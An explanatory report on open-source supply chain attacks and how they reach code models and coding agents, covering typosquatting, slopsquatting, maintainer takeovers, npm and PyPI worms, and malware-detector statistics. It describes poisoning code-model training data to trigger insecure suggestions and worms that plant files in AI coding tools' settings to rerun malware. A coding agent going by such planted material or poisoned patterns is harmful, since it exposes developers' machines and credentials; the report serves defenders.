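# How open-source supply chain attacks reach code models and the code they write

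## How could an attack on a package registry reach a code model?

Most modern software consists largely of code that its developers did not write. A team that needs to read spreadsheets or draw charts usually installs a package, which is published, reusable code that a tool can download and install by name. Packages come from registries, public services such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone with an account can publish. The packages that a piece of software needs to run are its dependencies. Software supply chain attacks target packages and the services that deliver them, because one malicious release can reach everyone who installs it.

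Code models, the language models people use to write or complete program code, are now part of the open-source supply chain. They learn from public code and documentation and recommend packages from the public registries. Newer ones also install those packages.

### What happens during an install

Someone who wants a Python script to total each month's sales from a spreadsheet will usually use pandas, a popular data-analysis package, and install it with `pip install pandas`. The installer, pip, looks the name up on PyPI unless the user has configured another source. According to the pip documentation, it then works out which other packages are required, builds those that need building, and installs everything, dependencies before the packages that rely on them. pandas needs NumPy for arithmetic and python-dateutil for dates, and python-dateutil needs a small package called six, so the user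 who asked for one package receives at least four.

Only a package's name connects the request to the code, and several attacks exploit this. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes two of them, typosquatting and dependency confusion. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a name that people easily mistake for a popular one. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one, and the installer may fetch the public copy. In a maintainer takeover, the attacker gains the right to publish new versions of someone else's trusted package without changing its name. GitHub reports that in recent attacks on npm, this often followed a phishing campaign against the package's maintainers.

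A package's code can run during installation, before anyone uses the package. Some Python packages arrive as source code, and pip has to run their own build instructions to install them. pip's *Secure installs* acknowledges that a default install involves running arbitrary code from the packages, and describes a setting that accepts only ready-built files. For years npm ran a dependency's install scripts automatically, and attackers used them to steal passwords and access keys. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12 of npm in July 2026, which runs such scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. Hostile code in the body of a package still runs when the program loads it.

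Unless given a version, pip installs the newest stable release of a package. Given a condition such as "1.0.4 or later", it installs the newest release that fits. Developers call this a floating version. A fixed or pinned version names one exact release. According to npm's *package-locks*, the same project file can produce different installs on different days, partly because someone may have published a new version in between. The lock file described in npm's *package-lock.json* prevents this by recording the exact tree of packages, including the dependencies of dependencies.

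A floating version picks up a malicious release during its exposure window, the time between its publication and its removal. A pinned version avoids this but stays on an old release even after the maintainers have fixed a flaw in it. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now tries to limit both risks by waiting until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, unless the update fixes a security problem.

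### Malicious is not the same as vulnerable

A malicious package contains code meant to harm whoever installs or runs it. A vulnerable package contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit and that somebody usually introduced by mistake. A CVE is the public record of one known vulnerability, and a CWE is a class of weakness, such as CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm.

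A vulnerable pandas release would work normally and harm nobody until an attacker found a way to reach the flaw, whereas a malicious package can do its damage within seconds of being installed. Developers can upgrade away from a vulnerable version, but the registry has to remove a malicious one, and its victims have to assume that their credentials have been stolen. Tools that compare a project's packages with lists of known problems work much better for vulnerable packages. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that such tools may pass a newly registered malicious package on a recognised registry because nobody has reported it yet.

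### How a code model learns, and what an agent adds

A code model learns from a training corpus of text and code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and influential example, OpenAI's Codex, whose Python data came from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Filters removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. These filters checked only a file's form, so neatly written malware could pass them.

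Corpora have since grown in size and variety. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, trained a mid-sized model for the software company JetBrains on about 10.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The training mixture was 70% web and general-knowledge text and 23% code at first, and 59% code by the last phase. The code included files from public repositories, web pages containing code and artificially generated examples, and the model trained on the raw repository files three times. Other developers add documentation. *MidTool* (2026), for example, kept tutorials, guides and example folders from good repositories, as well as developer-oriented web pages. A package's name can therefore reach a model through an install command in a tutorial as well as through a program that uses the package.

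During this stage the model learns to predict the next token, and each error slightly adjusts its internal numbers. It ends up with patterns rather than a copy of the registry, so it can produce a realistic name for a package that does not exist. It also has no information about versions released after its corpus was collected.

Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with automatic rewards. Coding tasks often come from real open-source projects. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the model read and edited files, ran commands and earned its reward when unit tests passed. Unit tests check whether a program works, so a program with a vulnerable dependency can still pass them.

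Training of this kind produces models suited to act as coding agents. A chat assistant answers the spreadsheet request with a script and the command to install pandas. A person reads the answer, may notice something odd, and decides whether to run it. A coding agent can read the project, edit its files and run commands, including install commands. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop until the task is complete. The agent adds pandas to the manifest, the file in which a project lists its dependencies, installs it, runs the script and corrects its own errors. It can also check the registry before choosing a package, which a model working from memory cannot. But it can install the package without a person first looking at the name.

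### The spreadsheet request along four routes

An attack can reach the spreadsheet script through the training corpus, the project the agent has open, a package name the model invents, or a real package that is unsafe.

As an example of the corpus route, suppose that many public scripts pass the contents of each spreadsheet cell to Python's `eval` function, which runs its input as code. This turns the text "3+4" into 7 with little effort, but it also lets anyone who can edit the spreadsheet run commands on the computer that runs the script. A model trained on enough of these scripts may reproduce the pattern in a new script for a user who never saw the originals. Chen and colleagues described this as picking up "bad habits" from training data, and also listed a compromised package among the things a model might suggest.

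Harmful material can enter a training corpus through accidental contamination or deliberate poisoning. Contamination can happen when a criminal writes malware to rob developers, a copy ends up in a public repository, and a company collects it along with other code. In poisoning, someone places material where corpus builders will find it, in order to change what the model does. Chen and colleagues pointed to earlier experiments in which researchers had poisoned the training data of code-completion tools and then triggered insecure suggestions, and they advised treating public training data as untrusted. Poisoning is more likely to change a model's behavior in a particular way, because a poisoner can repeat one message many times and tie it to a chosen kind of request, while contamination is scattered and not aimed at any particular effect.

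An attack on a package registry reaches a training corpus indirectly. Codex was trained on GitHub repositories, and Mellum 2 on repositories and web pages. A malicious package that exists only on PyPI or npm reaches such a corpus if somebody copies its code into a repository or if a web page recommends it. After a maintainer takeover, the malicious code may be only in the published package and not in the repository. Deleting a package from the registry does not remove copies that a corpus already holds.

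On the project route, an agent can copy unsafe code from the project it is working on, even if nothing was wrong with the model's training. Suppose a colleague once hurriedly wrote a function for reading spreadsheets that passes cells to `eval`. Asked to read another spreadsheet, the agent follows that example, because models continue the patterns in their context and following a project's conventions is usually good practice. Chen and colleagues found an early version of this effect in Codex, which produced buggier solutions when the prompt began with subtly buggy examples than when it began with correct ones. This can happen without an attacker or a registry, but an attacker who gets bad code into a project can cause the same effect.

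An attack through an invented name begins with package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. For example, an agent may make up a plausible name for a spreadsheet package and ask pip to install it. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts names from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package suggested for a Python project. Usually the install fails with an error and wastes a few seconds. Slopsquatting is registering a package under a name that models invent. If an attacker has done this, the same command succeeds, and the attacker's code may run with whatever access the agent has. Slopsquatting resembles typosquatting but relies on a model's error instead of a person's typo, and other users of the model may receive the same error.

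On the real-package route, the agent picks a package that exists, such as pandas, but the version is a problem or something has happened to the package. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a manifest that restricts pandas to releases below 3 when the latest release was 3.0.6. They call such a dependency stale, meaning that its declaration does not fetch the latest release. A stale version may have no known flaw, but it misses every repair made after it. Fetching the newest release can also go wrong. If an attacker had taken over pandas that morning and published a malicious release, the agent would install it. This route also includes misspelled names that lead to an existing typosquatted package, since the installer finds a real package.

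Only the corpus route requires a contaminated or poisoned corpus. Stale versions also come from training data, but from accurate data that has aged. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) assumed that the models were not malicious, that their training data was not poisoned, and that attackers had no more access than any other user. They gave 439,138 prompts to four models from the GPT and Llama families and found all eleven kinds of supply chain threat they looked for, including invented packages and outdated or vulnerable components. The models are old now, so the rates may have changed, but the result shows that cleaning the corpus cannot close every route.

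### What has to be measured

Researchers can seldom tell from the code alone how a bad line got into a finished script. An agent that calls `eval` may have learned the habit in training or copied it from another file in the project. Researchers can separate these explanations only by holding one thing constant, for instance by giving the same model the same task in a sound project and in a flawed one. Each route also has several steps, and researchers can infer little about the others from a figure for one.

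| Route | Needs a contaminated or poisoned corpus? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Yes | How much malicious or insecure material public sources hold; how much survives the filters; how often the trained model reproduces it in answer to ordinary requests |
| Open project | No | How often real projects contain the flaw; how much more often the model writes it there than in a sound project |
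| Invented name | No | How often models invent names; whether the same names recur; whether anyone registers them; who installs the result |
| Real package | No | How many chosen versions had a known vulnerability at the time; how long malicious releases stay available; how many installs fall within that window |

Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a high rate at an early step can still result in little harm. A model might invent a package in one answer out of twenty and expose nobody, as long as no attacker has registered any of the names. Conversely, one malicious release of a package that millions of projects fetch automatically may be a negligible share of a registry's releases that year and still reach more machines than all the invented names together.

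## How common are malicious packages, and how are they counted?

Researchers can count only the malicious packages that somebody has caught, so every published figure depends on who looked, which packages they checked, and what tool they used. The figures differ by a factor of thousands. Sonatype, which sells supply chain security products, reported 512,847 new malicious packages in 2024, most of them on npm. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) scanned new releases on PyPI for 37 days in spring 2025 and caught 92 malicious packages, as reported in *One Detector Fits All*.

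### The first catalogues

In 2020 Marc Ohm and colleagues published the Backstabber's Knife Collection, an early catalogue of 174 malicious packages used in real attacks on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. A year earlier, Markus Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others, and that an attacker who controlled a very small number of maintainer accounts could reach most of the registry. A count of malicious packages alone does not measure damage, because thousands of projects may depend on one of them and none on another.

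The catalogues have since grown. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, drew their sample from a catalogue of PyPI malware that expanded from 9,536 packages to more than 10,000 during the study. Such totals are noisy. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, gathered 9,551 npm package versions that earlier datasets and security advisories listed as malicious. They discarded 262 duplicates and 1,502 empty placeholders, which npm puts in place of packages it has removed. Three experts then reviewed the rest and kept only those that at least two of them agreed did something recognizably malicious, which removed another 1,367. This left 6,420 versions, about two-thirds of the original list, belonging to 4,286 packages.

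Attackers also publish the same code under many names. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of PyPI, extracted the harmful code from 8,543 malicious packages and found only 2,283 distinct snippets. A sharp rise in a catalogue's total can therefore come from one attacker using a script to register names in bulk.

### Names that people mistake for others

Many malicious packages rely on misleading names. Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for typosquatting by counting the single-character changes needed to turn a package's name into that of a popular package, a measure called the Levenshtein distance. Neupane and colleagues (2023) sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 kinds of name confusion, including typosquatting. Attackers also reversed the order of the words in a name, replaced a word with another of similar meaning, or used a British spelling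 where the original had an American one. On npm, a name can begin with a scope, a prefix that identifies the publisher, and some attackers published an unscoped package whose name looked like the scoped original.

Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) extended the list in *ConfuGuard* after studying six registries, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Where names include the publisher, attackers imitate the publisher or make small changes to several parts of the name at once. In Go, whose package names contain web domains, they use a domain that resembles a trusted one. They also register package names that match words people type as commands, so that someone who leaves out two hyphens installs a package instead of opening a help page.

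A similar name is weak evidence of an attack. Neupane and colleagues' method flagged 640,482 packages with suspicious names in which malware checks found nothing. Jiang and colleagues examined the 601 packages they could still open from a random sample of these. They judged 464 (77.2%) harmless and suspected that the other 137 were preparation for attacks, with misleading names but no harmful code yet. That suspicion depends on the publishers' intent, which is hard to confirm, but delayed attacks do occur. In 32 of 240 confirmed npm attacks, attackers added the malware five or more days after the package first appeared, so scanning only first releases would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues reduced false alarms by also checking details such as who maintains a package and whether its purpose differs from that of the package it resembles. Analysts at their industry partner confirmed 301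 attacks in their system's first three months of use.

Name comparison does not detect dependency confusion, because the attacker copies a private name that is not in the public registry. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated the technique in 2021 by publishing test packages under the names of companies' internal packages. The companies' own systems, including those at Apple and Microsoft, installed them.

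### Three scans of PyPI

Three teams have each built a detector, run it on new PyPI uploads, and checked the alerts by hand. Montaruli and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as install hooks, calls to sensitive functions, and encoded text. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, mapped the function calls in each package and gave more weight to sensitive functions near the center of the map. In their PyPI study, Guo and colleagues used a language model to describe code as a sequence of actions, then compared the sequence with patterns from known malicious and harmless packages.

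| Scan | Period | What the team examined | Malicious packages found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montaruli and colleagues | 31 March to 6 May 2025 | 91,949 releases | 92 | 0.10% |
| Gao and colleagues | 21 December 2024 to 28 January 2025 | 64,348 uploads | 113 | 0.18% |
| Guo and colleagues | March to June 2024 | 8,249 new packages | 219 | 2.7% |

The highest share is about 27 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from what each team counted rather than from any change in PyPI's safety within a year. In their 2025 scan, Montaruli and colleagues counted every release, including routine updates, for a total of 91,949 releases from 38,567 packages. Established projects publish updates often, whereas a malicious package seldom lasts long enough to have many. The 219 packages that Guo and colleagues reported had 287 versions between them. If the 92 malicious releases in the 2025 scan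 all belonged to different packages, the share per package would be 0.24%.

A typosquatter has to publish a new package, and Guo and colleagues examined only those, though they may not have seen all of them. Their 2024 scan covered 8,249 packages in three months, or about 2,700 a month. PyPI held about 619,000 packages in January 2025, according to Jiang and colleagues, and 717,280 by mid-2026, according to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026). That is a net growth of nearly 6,000 a month. The years differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scan covered only part of the new packages. The 2.7% could be too high or too low for the rest.

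The share a scan measures also depends on its timing. Montaruli and colleagues traced the malicious packages they found to 22 campaigns, groups of packages with nearly identical code that usually appeared on the same day or within a few days. A short scan that happens to catch a large campaign will show a high share.

The detectors' settings also affect the result. Montaruli and colleagues compared their scan with two public databases of known malicious packages and found that their detector had missed 124 malicious releases. The true number was therefore at least 216, or 0.23% of all releases. With a looser setting, the detector would have found 180 of the 216. Gao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did not measure how many malicious packages their scans missed, and they reported only previously unidentified packages, so their totals are minimums. Of these figures, 0.23% is the best supported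 estimate for all PyPI releases.

The teams also had to decide what counts as malicious. Montaruli and colleagues included 13 proof-of-concept packages, which sent basic details such as the computer's name to a suspicious address. Gao and colleagues rejected 31 of their detector's 144 alerts, 25 of them for test demos that used suspicious functions harmlessly and six for pranks.

These shares don't measure the risk a typical developer faces on each install. Over the same 37 days, Montaruli and colleagues also followed 584 packages that a large software company uses, and none of those packages' 1,596 releases was malicious. The danger is concentrated in new and obscure packages, except in the rare cases when an attacker hijacks a trusted one.

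Another estimate, from Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, is one malicious package for about every 73 harmless ones. They compared the size of PyPI with a catalogue of more than 10,000 malicious packages. But the catalogue covers years of packages that PyPI has already removed, while the registry's size counts only the packages it holds now, so the ratio does not give the chance that a package on PyPI today is malicious.

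### Why a 0.1% false alarm rate is still high

Because malicious packages are so rare, even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose PyPI receives 100,000 releases, of which 235 are malicious, the proportion that Montaruli and colleagues found. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,765 harmless releases. If it catches 43% of the malicious ones, as theirs did at that setting, it also flags about 100 of those, so about half of its alerts are wrong.

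In the real scan, the detector raised 92 correct alerts and 81 false ones. On a test set of 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless releases, the same detector would raise about 21,300 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so almost all its alerts would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the packages are malicious.

A looser setting finds more malware but quickly swamps reviewers with false alarms, as Montaruli and colleagues' results for the same 37 days show:

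| Maximum false alarm rate | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms | Correct alerts as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |

PyPI introduced a malware scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. PyPI's maintainers told earlier researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts. Montaruli and colleagues calculate that at the 0.1% setting, and at one minute per alert, the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But reviewers would have to check every alert to find the false ones, and all the alerts together would take about 33 minutes a week, which is more than the maintainers said they could spend.

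### Downloads, victims and mirrors

Reports of malicious packages often give download counts, but these are not counts of victims, because PyPI records a download whenever anything fetches a file. The download may come from a developer's installer, a security scanner inspecting new uploads, a service copying the registry, or an automated build that reinstalls the same packages many times a day. Scanners and copying services can fetch a malicious file without running it. The research teams above also added to the counts, since they had to collect each package before they could examine it.

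Guo and colleagues found 219 malicious packages on PyPI and counted 39,420 downloads of them in three months, an average of 180 each. Their examples suggest that many of these downloads were automated. Several packages had names that marked them as tests or coursework, which few people would install by accident, yet each had between 84 and 466 downloads. Downloads also rose with the number of versions, as one would expect if automated tools fetched every new version. One package with version numbers from 0.1.12 to 0.1.30 had 3,137 downloads, or about 165 per version, close to what many single-version packages received.

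PyPI's count can also miss victims because it does not include people who install from a mirror. A mirror is a copy of a registry that a company or university hosts, often to give nearby users faster downloads. Guo and colleagues searched six mirrors in China and found more than 4,500 malicious packages in about 7,200 versions, with more than 200,000 downloads. People who use a mirror can still install a malicious package after PyPI has deleted it.

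The 4,500 adds up the counts from six mirrors, so it includes some packages more than once. The Tencent and Douban mirrors held 1,225 and 1,219 malicious packages, and the Tsinghua and BFSU mirrors held 1,039 and 1,034. The numbers of versions were also nearly equal within each pair. If each pair held mostly the same packages, there would be roughly 1,200 to 2,300 different packages. Mirrors do not have to keep deleted packages, and Huawei's had only two malicious packages and Aliyun's had one. Tsinghua and Tencent removed theirs after the researchers told them.

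Copies of removed packages remain on npm mirrors. For their comparison of npm malware detectors, Guo and colleagues used mirrors to recover 4,547 malicious versions that npm no longer offered.

### How well detectors work

That comparison tested 11 tools, some in several variants, on the 6,420 malicious versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. According to the study, most of the differences between the tools arise because harmful and harmless packages use the same functions. A function that starts another program can run an ordinary build step or give an attacker control of the computer, and a detector has to infer which of these the package's author intended.

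Tools that flagged any sensitive function caught nearly all the malware but raised too many false alarms. One variant of Packj found 98.7% of the malicious versions but also flagged more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless packages. GENIE required much stricter evidence, and its alerts were almost always correct, but it missed more than half of the malware. GuardDog, an open-source tool from Datadog that checks whether sensitive data flows to a network connection, did best among the conventional tools. It found 89.9% of the malware, and 97.0% of its alerts were correct.

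IntelGuard did best overall, finding 93.8% of the malware with 98.2% of its alerts correct. It gives a language model similar examples from a collection of reports on known malware to compare the code against. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, used the same language model without such examples and found only 44.4%. SocketAI's instructions had the model challenge its earlier conclusions, which often led it to withdraw correct alerts.

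These scores come from a test set in which almost half the packages were malicious. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5% of them. If it performed the same way on releases of which 0.23% were malicious, about one alert in eight would be correct. Its real performance might be better, since popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than ordinary ones.

Detectors are also less accurate on new material. The model that Montaruli and colleagues trained caught about 95% of the malware in a standard test set but only about 69% in a live feed from PyPI, with the false alarm rate set at 1% in both cases. Gao and colleagues trained a model on packages from 2021 and 2022, and the share of malware it caught fell from 80.3% for those years to 53.4% for 2024. The npm comparison suggests that accuracy fell because malware became simpler. About 80% of the malicious versions did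 not disguise their behavior. Many had become so short and plain that they resembled ordinary packages, and models trained on older, more elaborate malware missed them.

Some malicious packages contain no harmful program code. In the npm collection, 21.2% relied entirely on a command in the package's install script, which tools that read only the code files miss. Version 12 of npm no longer runs these scripts by default, so attackers may move their code into the body of the package. Some attackers on PyPI already do this. In the 2025 scan, only 35 of the 92 malicious packages had their harmful code in the setup file that runs during installation, whereas 94.4% of those that Guo and colleagues found in 2024 attacked at install time.

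Language models can also detect malware without a specialized tool around them. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues tested 13 models with five kinds of prompt and several settings. They scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the malware and most of its alerts are correct. The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest. The models seldom missed malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, more than half of the alerts were wrong. Asking only for a verdict gave an average score of 0.74, while adding a few worked examples lowered it to 0.23.

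The test had only 103 files, 10 of them malicious. A single false alarm among the 93 harmless files would be a rate of 1.1%, so the test was too small to show whether any model comes near the 0.1% that a registry needs. The harmless packages were also short, with at most 260 lines of code. On a larger test in their PyPI study, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, without a collection of known patterns to consult, wrongly flagged 115 of 2,394 harmless packages, or 4.8%. At that rate, it would raise roughly 120 false alarms a day on the releases PyPI received in spring 2025, when about six malicious ones arrived each day. When the researchers scrambled the code of harmless packages, as attackers sometimes do with malware, GPT-4.1 flagged 637 of 1,019 without the patterns and 25 with them.

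## What happens when a trusted package is taken over?

In a maintainer takeover, the victim requests the right package by its correct name, and the registry delivers the attacker's version. Checking the spelling of the name, which can catch a typosquatted package, does not help here, and neither do detectors that compare names. People who already use the package may receive the bad release without requesting it. If their project accepts a floating version, the next routine build fetches it.

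PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published after two takeovers in March 2026, also distinguishes hijacked packages, which already have users, from most malware on PyPI, which arrives as new packages that still have to attract users. According to PyPI, attackers take over packages by exploiting weaknesses in a project's repository, release process or logins, or by stealing credentials from developers who install the latest version of infected software. Credentials stolen this way may give attackers access to more packages, so the attack can repeat.

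### Three earlier takeovers

In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, had stopped using it and gave the publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a new dependency, and in early October a release of that dependency included code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. At the time, event-stream had about two million downloads a week. The malicious code stayed available for about seven weeks, until a developer looked into an odd warning message and npm removed it in late November.

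In October 2021 somebody hijacked the npm account used to publish ua-parser-js, which websites use to identify a visitor's browser, and released three versions that mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords. The maintainer became suspicious when hundreds of spam messages filled his inbox, perhaps sent to hide warnings about the new releases. He published clean versions after about four hours.

The 2024 takeover of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, took years to prepare. An account under the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then published two releases containing a backdoor that could have given its owner access to other people's servers. About five weeks after the first release, a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins were taking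 half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. By then the releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public repository.

### Shai-Hulud, a worm that publishes itself

Each of those attackers took over one project. In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud automated such takeovers. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how the worm searched infected machines for credentials to GitHub and cloud services, then logged in to npm as the compromised developer and published infected versions of other packages. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to security companies cited by CISA.

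The worm returned in November. NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, reported almost 500 affected packages. The new version was also more destructive, deleting the files in the user's home folder if it could neither find nor use the credentials it needed. Neither alert gives an exposure window. A single figure would mean little for a worm, since each infected version is published and removed at a different time.

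### axios, 31 March 2026

JavaScript programs use the axios package to exchange data over the web. Its two release lines typically get more than 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to Google's report on the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). The attacker published a malicious version in each line, so projects still on the older one were also at risk.

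*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes at length the lead maintainer Jason Saayman's explanation of how he lost control of his npm account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, busy channels and what he took to be fake profiles of its staff. He then joined a video meeting, apparently with several people, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed gave the attacker control of the machine, including his npm login.

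The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC. Outsiders detected it around 01:00, and users began reporting it on the project's GitHub page, where the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. At 01:38 another member of the project drew attention to the deleted reports and contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15, so most of the 2 hours and 54 minutes of exposure came after detection.

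Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, its name for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, because the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before and connected to servers that overlapped with the group's earlier ones. Both are standard grounds for attribution, but they rest on Google's own records of the group.

At axios's average weekly download rate, projects would have downloaded about 3.2 million copies of the package, counting all versions, during those 2 hours and 54 minutes. Only projects whose settings accepted the newest release could have received the malicious versions. Larsen and colleagues also warned of wider effects, because other popular packages depend on axios.

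### litellm and telnyx, March 2026

A week earlier, attackers had compromised litellm, a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, an already compromised security scanner that the project ran in its build system. The attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions straight to PyPI. The project's GitHub repository and its official Docker image, which pins its dependencies, did not contain the malicious code. LiteLLM warned that people could be affected even if they hadn't installed the package themselves, for example if an AI agent framework had installed it as a dependency with no fixed version.

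FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI and describes the discovery in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*. As with axios, the attackers appear to have interfered with the project's channel for warnings. According to FutureSearch, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and the owner's account closed it.

LiteLLM and PyPI gave different official figures for how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM estimated about 40 minutes while it was still investigating. PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but people normally install litellm about 1,700 times a minute, which would make only 68,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes.

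At the normal rate, there would have been about 258,000 installs over the longer window, from which PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of litellm installs had no pinned version. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the 119,000 downloads presumably include some by security scanners, and the attack fell on a Tuesday, when people probably install more than the weekly average. Even so, a large share of the people and automated systems that installed litellm that morning took the newest version.

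The same credential theft led to malicious releases of telnyx, another popular package. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine, but the releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than in the previous case, because the first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes to arrive and the quarantine took another 1 hour and 57 minutes. PyPI depends heavily on such outside reports because 700 to 800 new projects appear there every day.

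### The worms of 2026

Larsen and colleagues attributed the attacks on Trivy and litellm to a group called TeamPCP, and warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials might be in circulation. By late April a new worm campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, was attacking packages on npm and PyPI. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspects the same group.

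In May the campaign hit TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), based on the project's own review, reports that the attacker abused TanStack's automated release system to publish 84 malicious versions in six minutes. An outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour, but npm still installs deprecated versions, with a warning, and it didn't remove the files until later that evening. One victim was Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the attackers got into the company's GitHub environment but not into customers' systems.

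Attackers compromised other projects within weeks. Microsoft (2026) reported that an attacker had taken over the account of a maintainer of AntV, a set of charting packages. GitHub responded by removing 640 malicious packages and cancelling 61,274 npm access tokens, according to Microsoft figures cited in VPN Central's *Mini Shai-Hulud attack hits @antv npm packages*. In June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after a worm called Miasma used stolen credentials to plant malware in them. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the malware targeted AI coding agents.

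On 28 July GitHub described the changes it had made to npm and its build service to disrupt such attacks. A week later ChainDrop, the year's largest worm, started from the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small storage package that many others depend on. The attackers put their code into keyv's repository and let the project's normal release process publish it, so the result had valid provenance, a signed record of which repository and build system produced a package. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, notes that provenance verifies the build but not the source code. Most later releases bypassed that process. Microsoft found that many had no matching change in the project's repository, because the worm modified the published package directly and uploaded it again with stolen credentials.

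Estimates of ChainDrop's size depend on what is counted and when:

- CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, counted over 1,300 malicious versions on 6 August.
- SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* gives more than 2,200 versions of 440 packages, spread from an initial 11.
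- Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, adds up the normal downloads of all the affected packages, including their clean versions.

The last figure is a poor guide to how many people the worm reached. By default, npm accepts small updates but not a new major version, so a project set to use version 5 of keyv would not have received the malicious 6.0.0. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in 10 separate environments. Unit 42 can observe only some of the world's computers, so the true number is surely higher, but nobody has shown that it is close to the download totals.

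ChainDrop also targeted coding tools. According to Microsoft, it used stolen GitHub credentials to add files to the Claude and Visual Studio Code settings in repositories, so that someone who later worked on an infected project with either tool could restart the malware without installing anything from npm.

At the end of August another worm spread from a package that generates code for web developers. All ten malicious versions had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the worm could republish itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. A month later Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described a worm that hit npm and PyPI at the same time and activated when somebody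 ran the code, not during installation, so npm's new default of blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. By October Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, had listed a further compromise, of Tensorlake, and called the pattern ordinary. Most of what is known about the worms since August comes from security companies that sell protection against them, and their counts may change as registries publish their own.

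| Case | How the attacker got in | Exposure window | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Maintainer handed over the rights | About 7 weeks | About 2 million downloads a week |
| ua-parser-js, 2021 | Hijacked npm account | About 4 hours | Millions of downloads a week |
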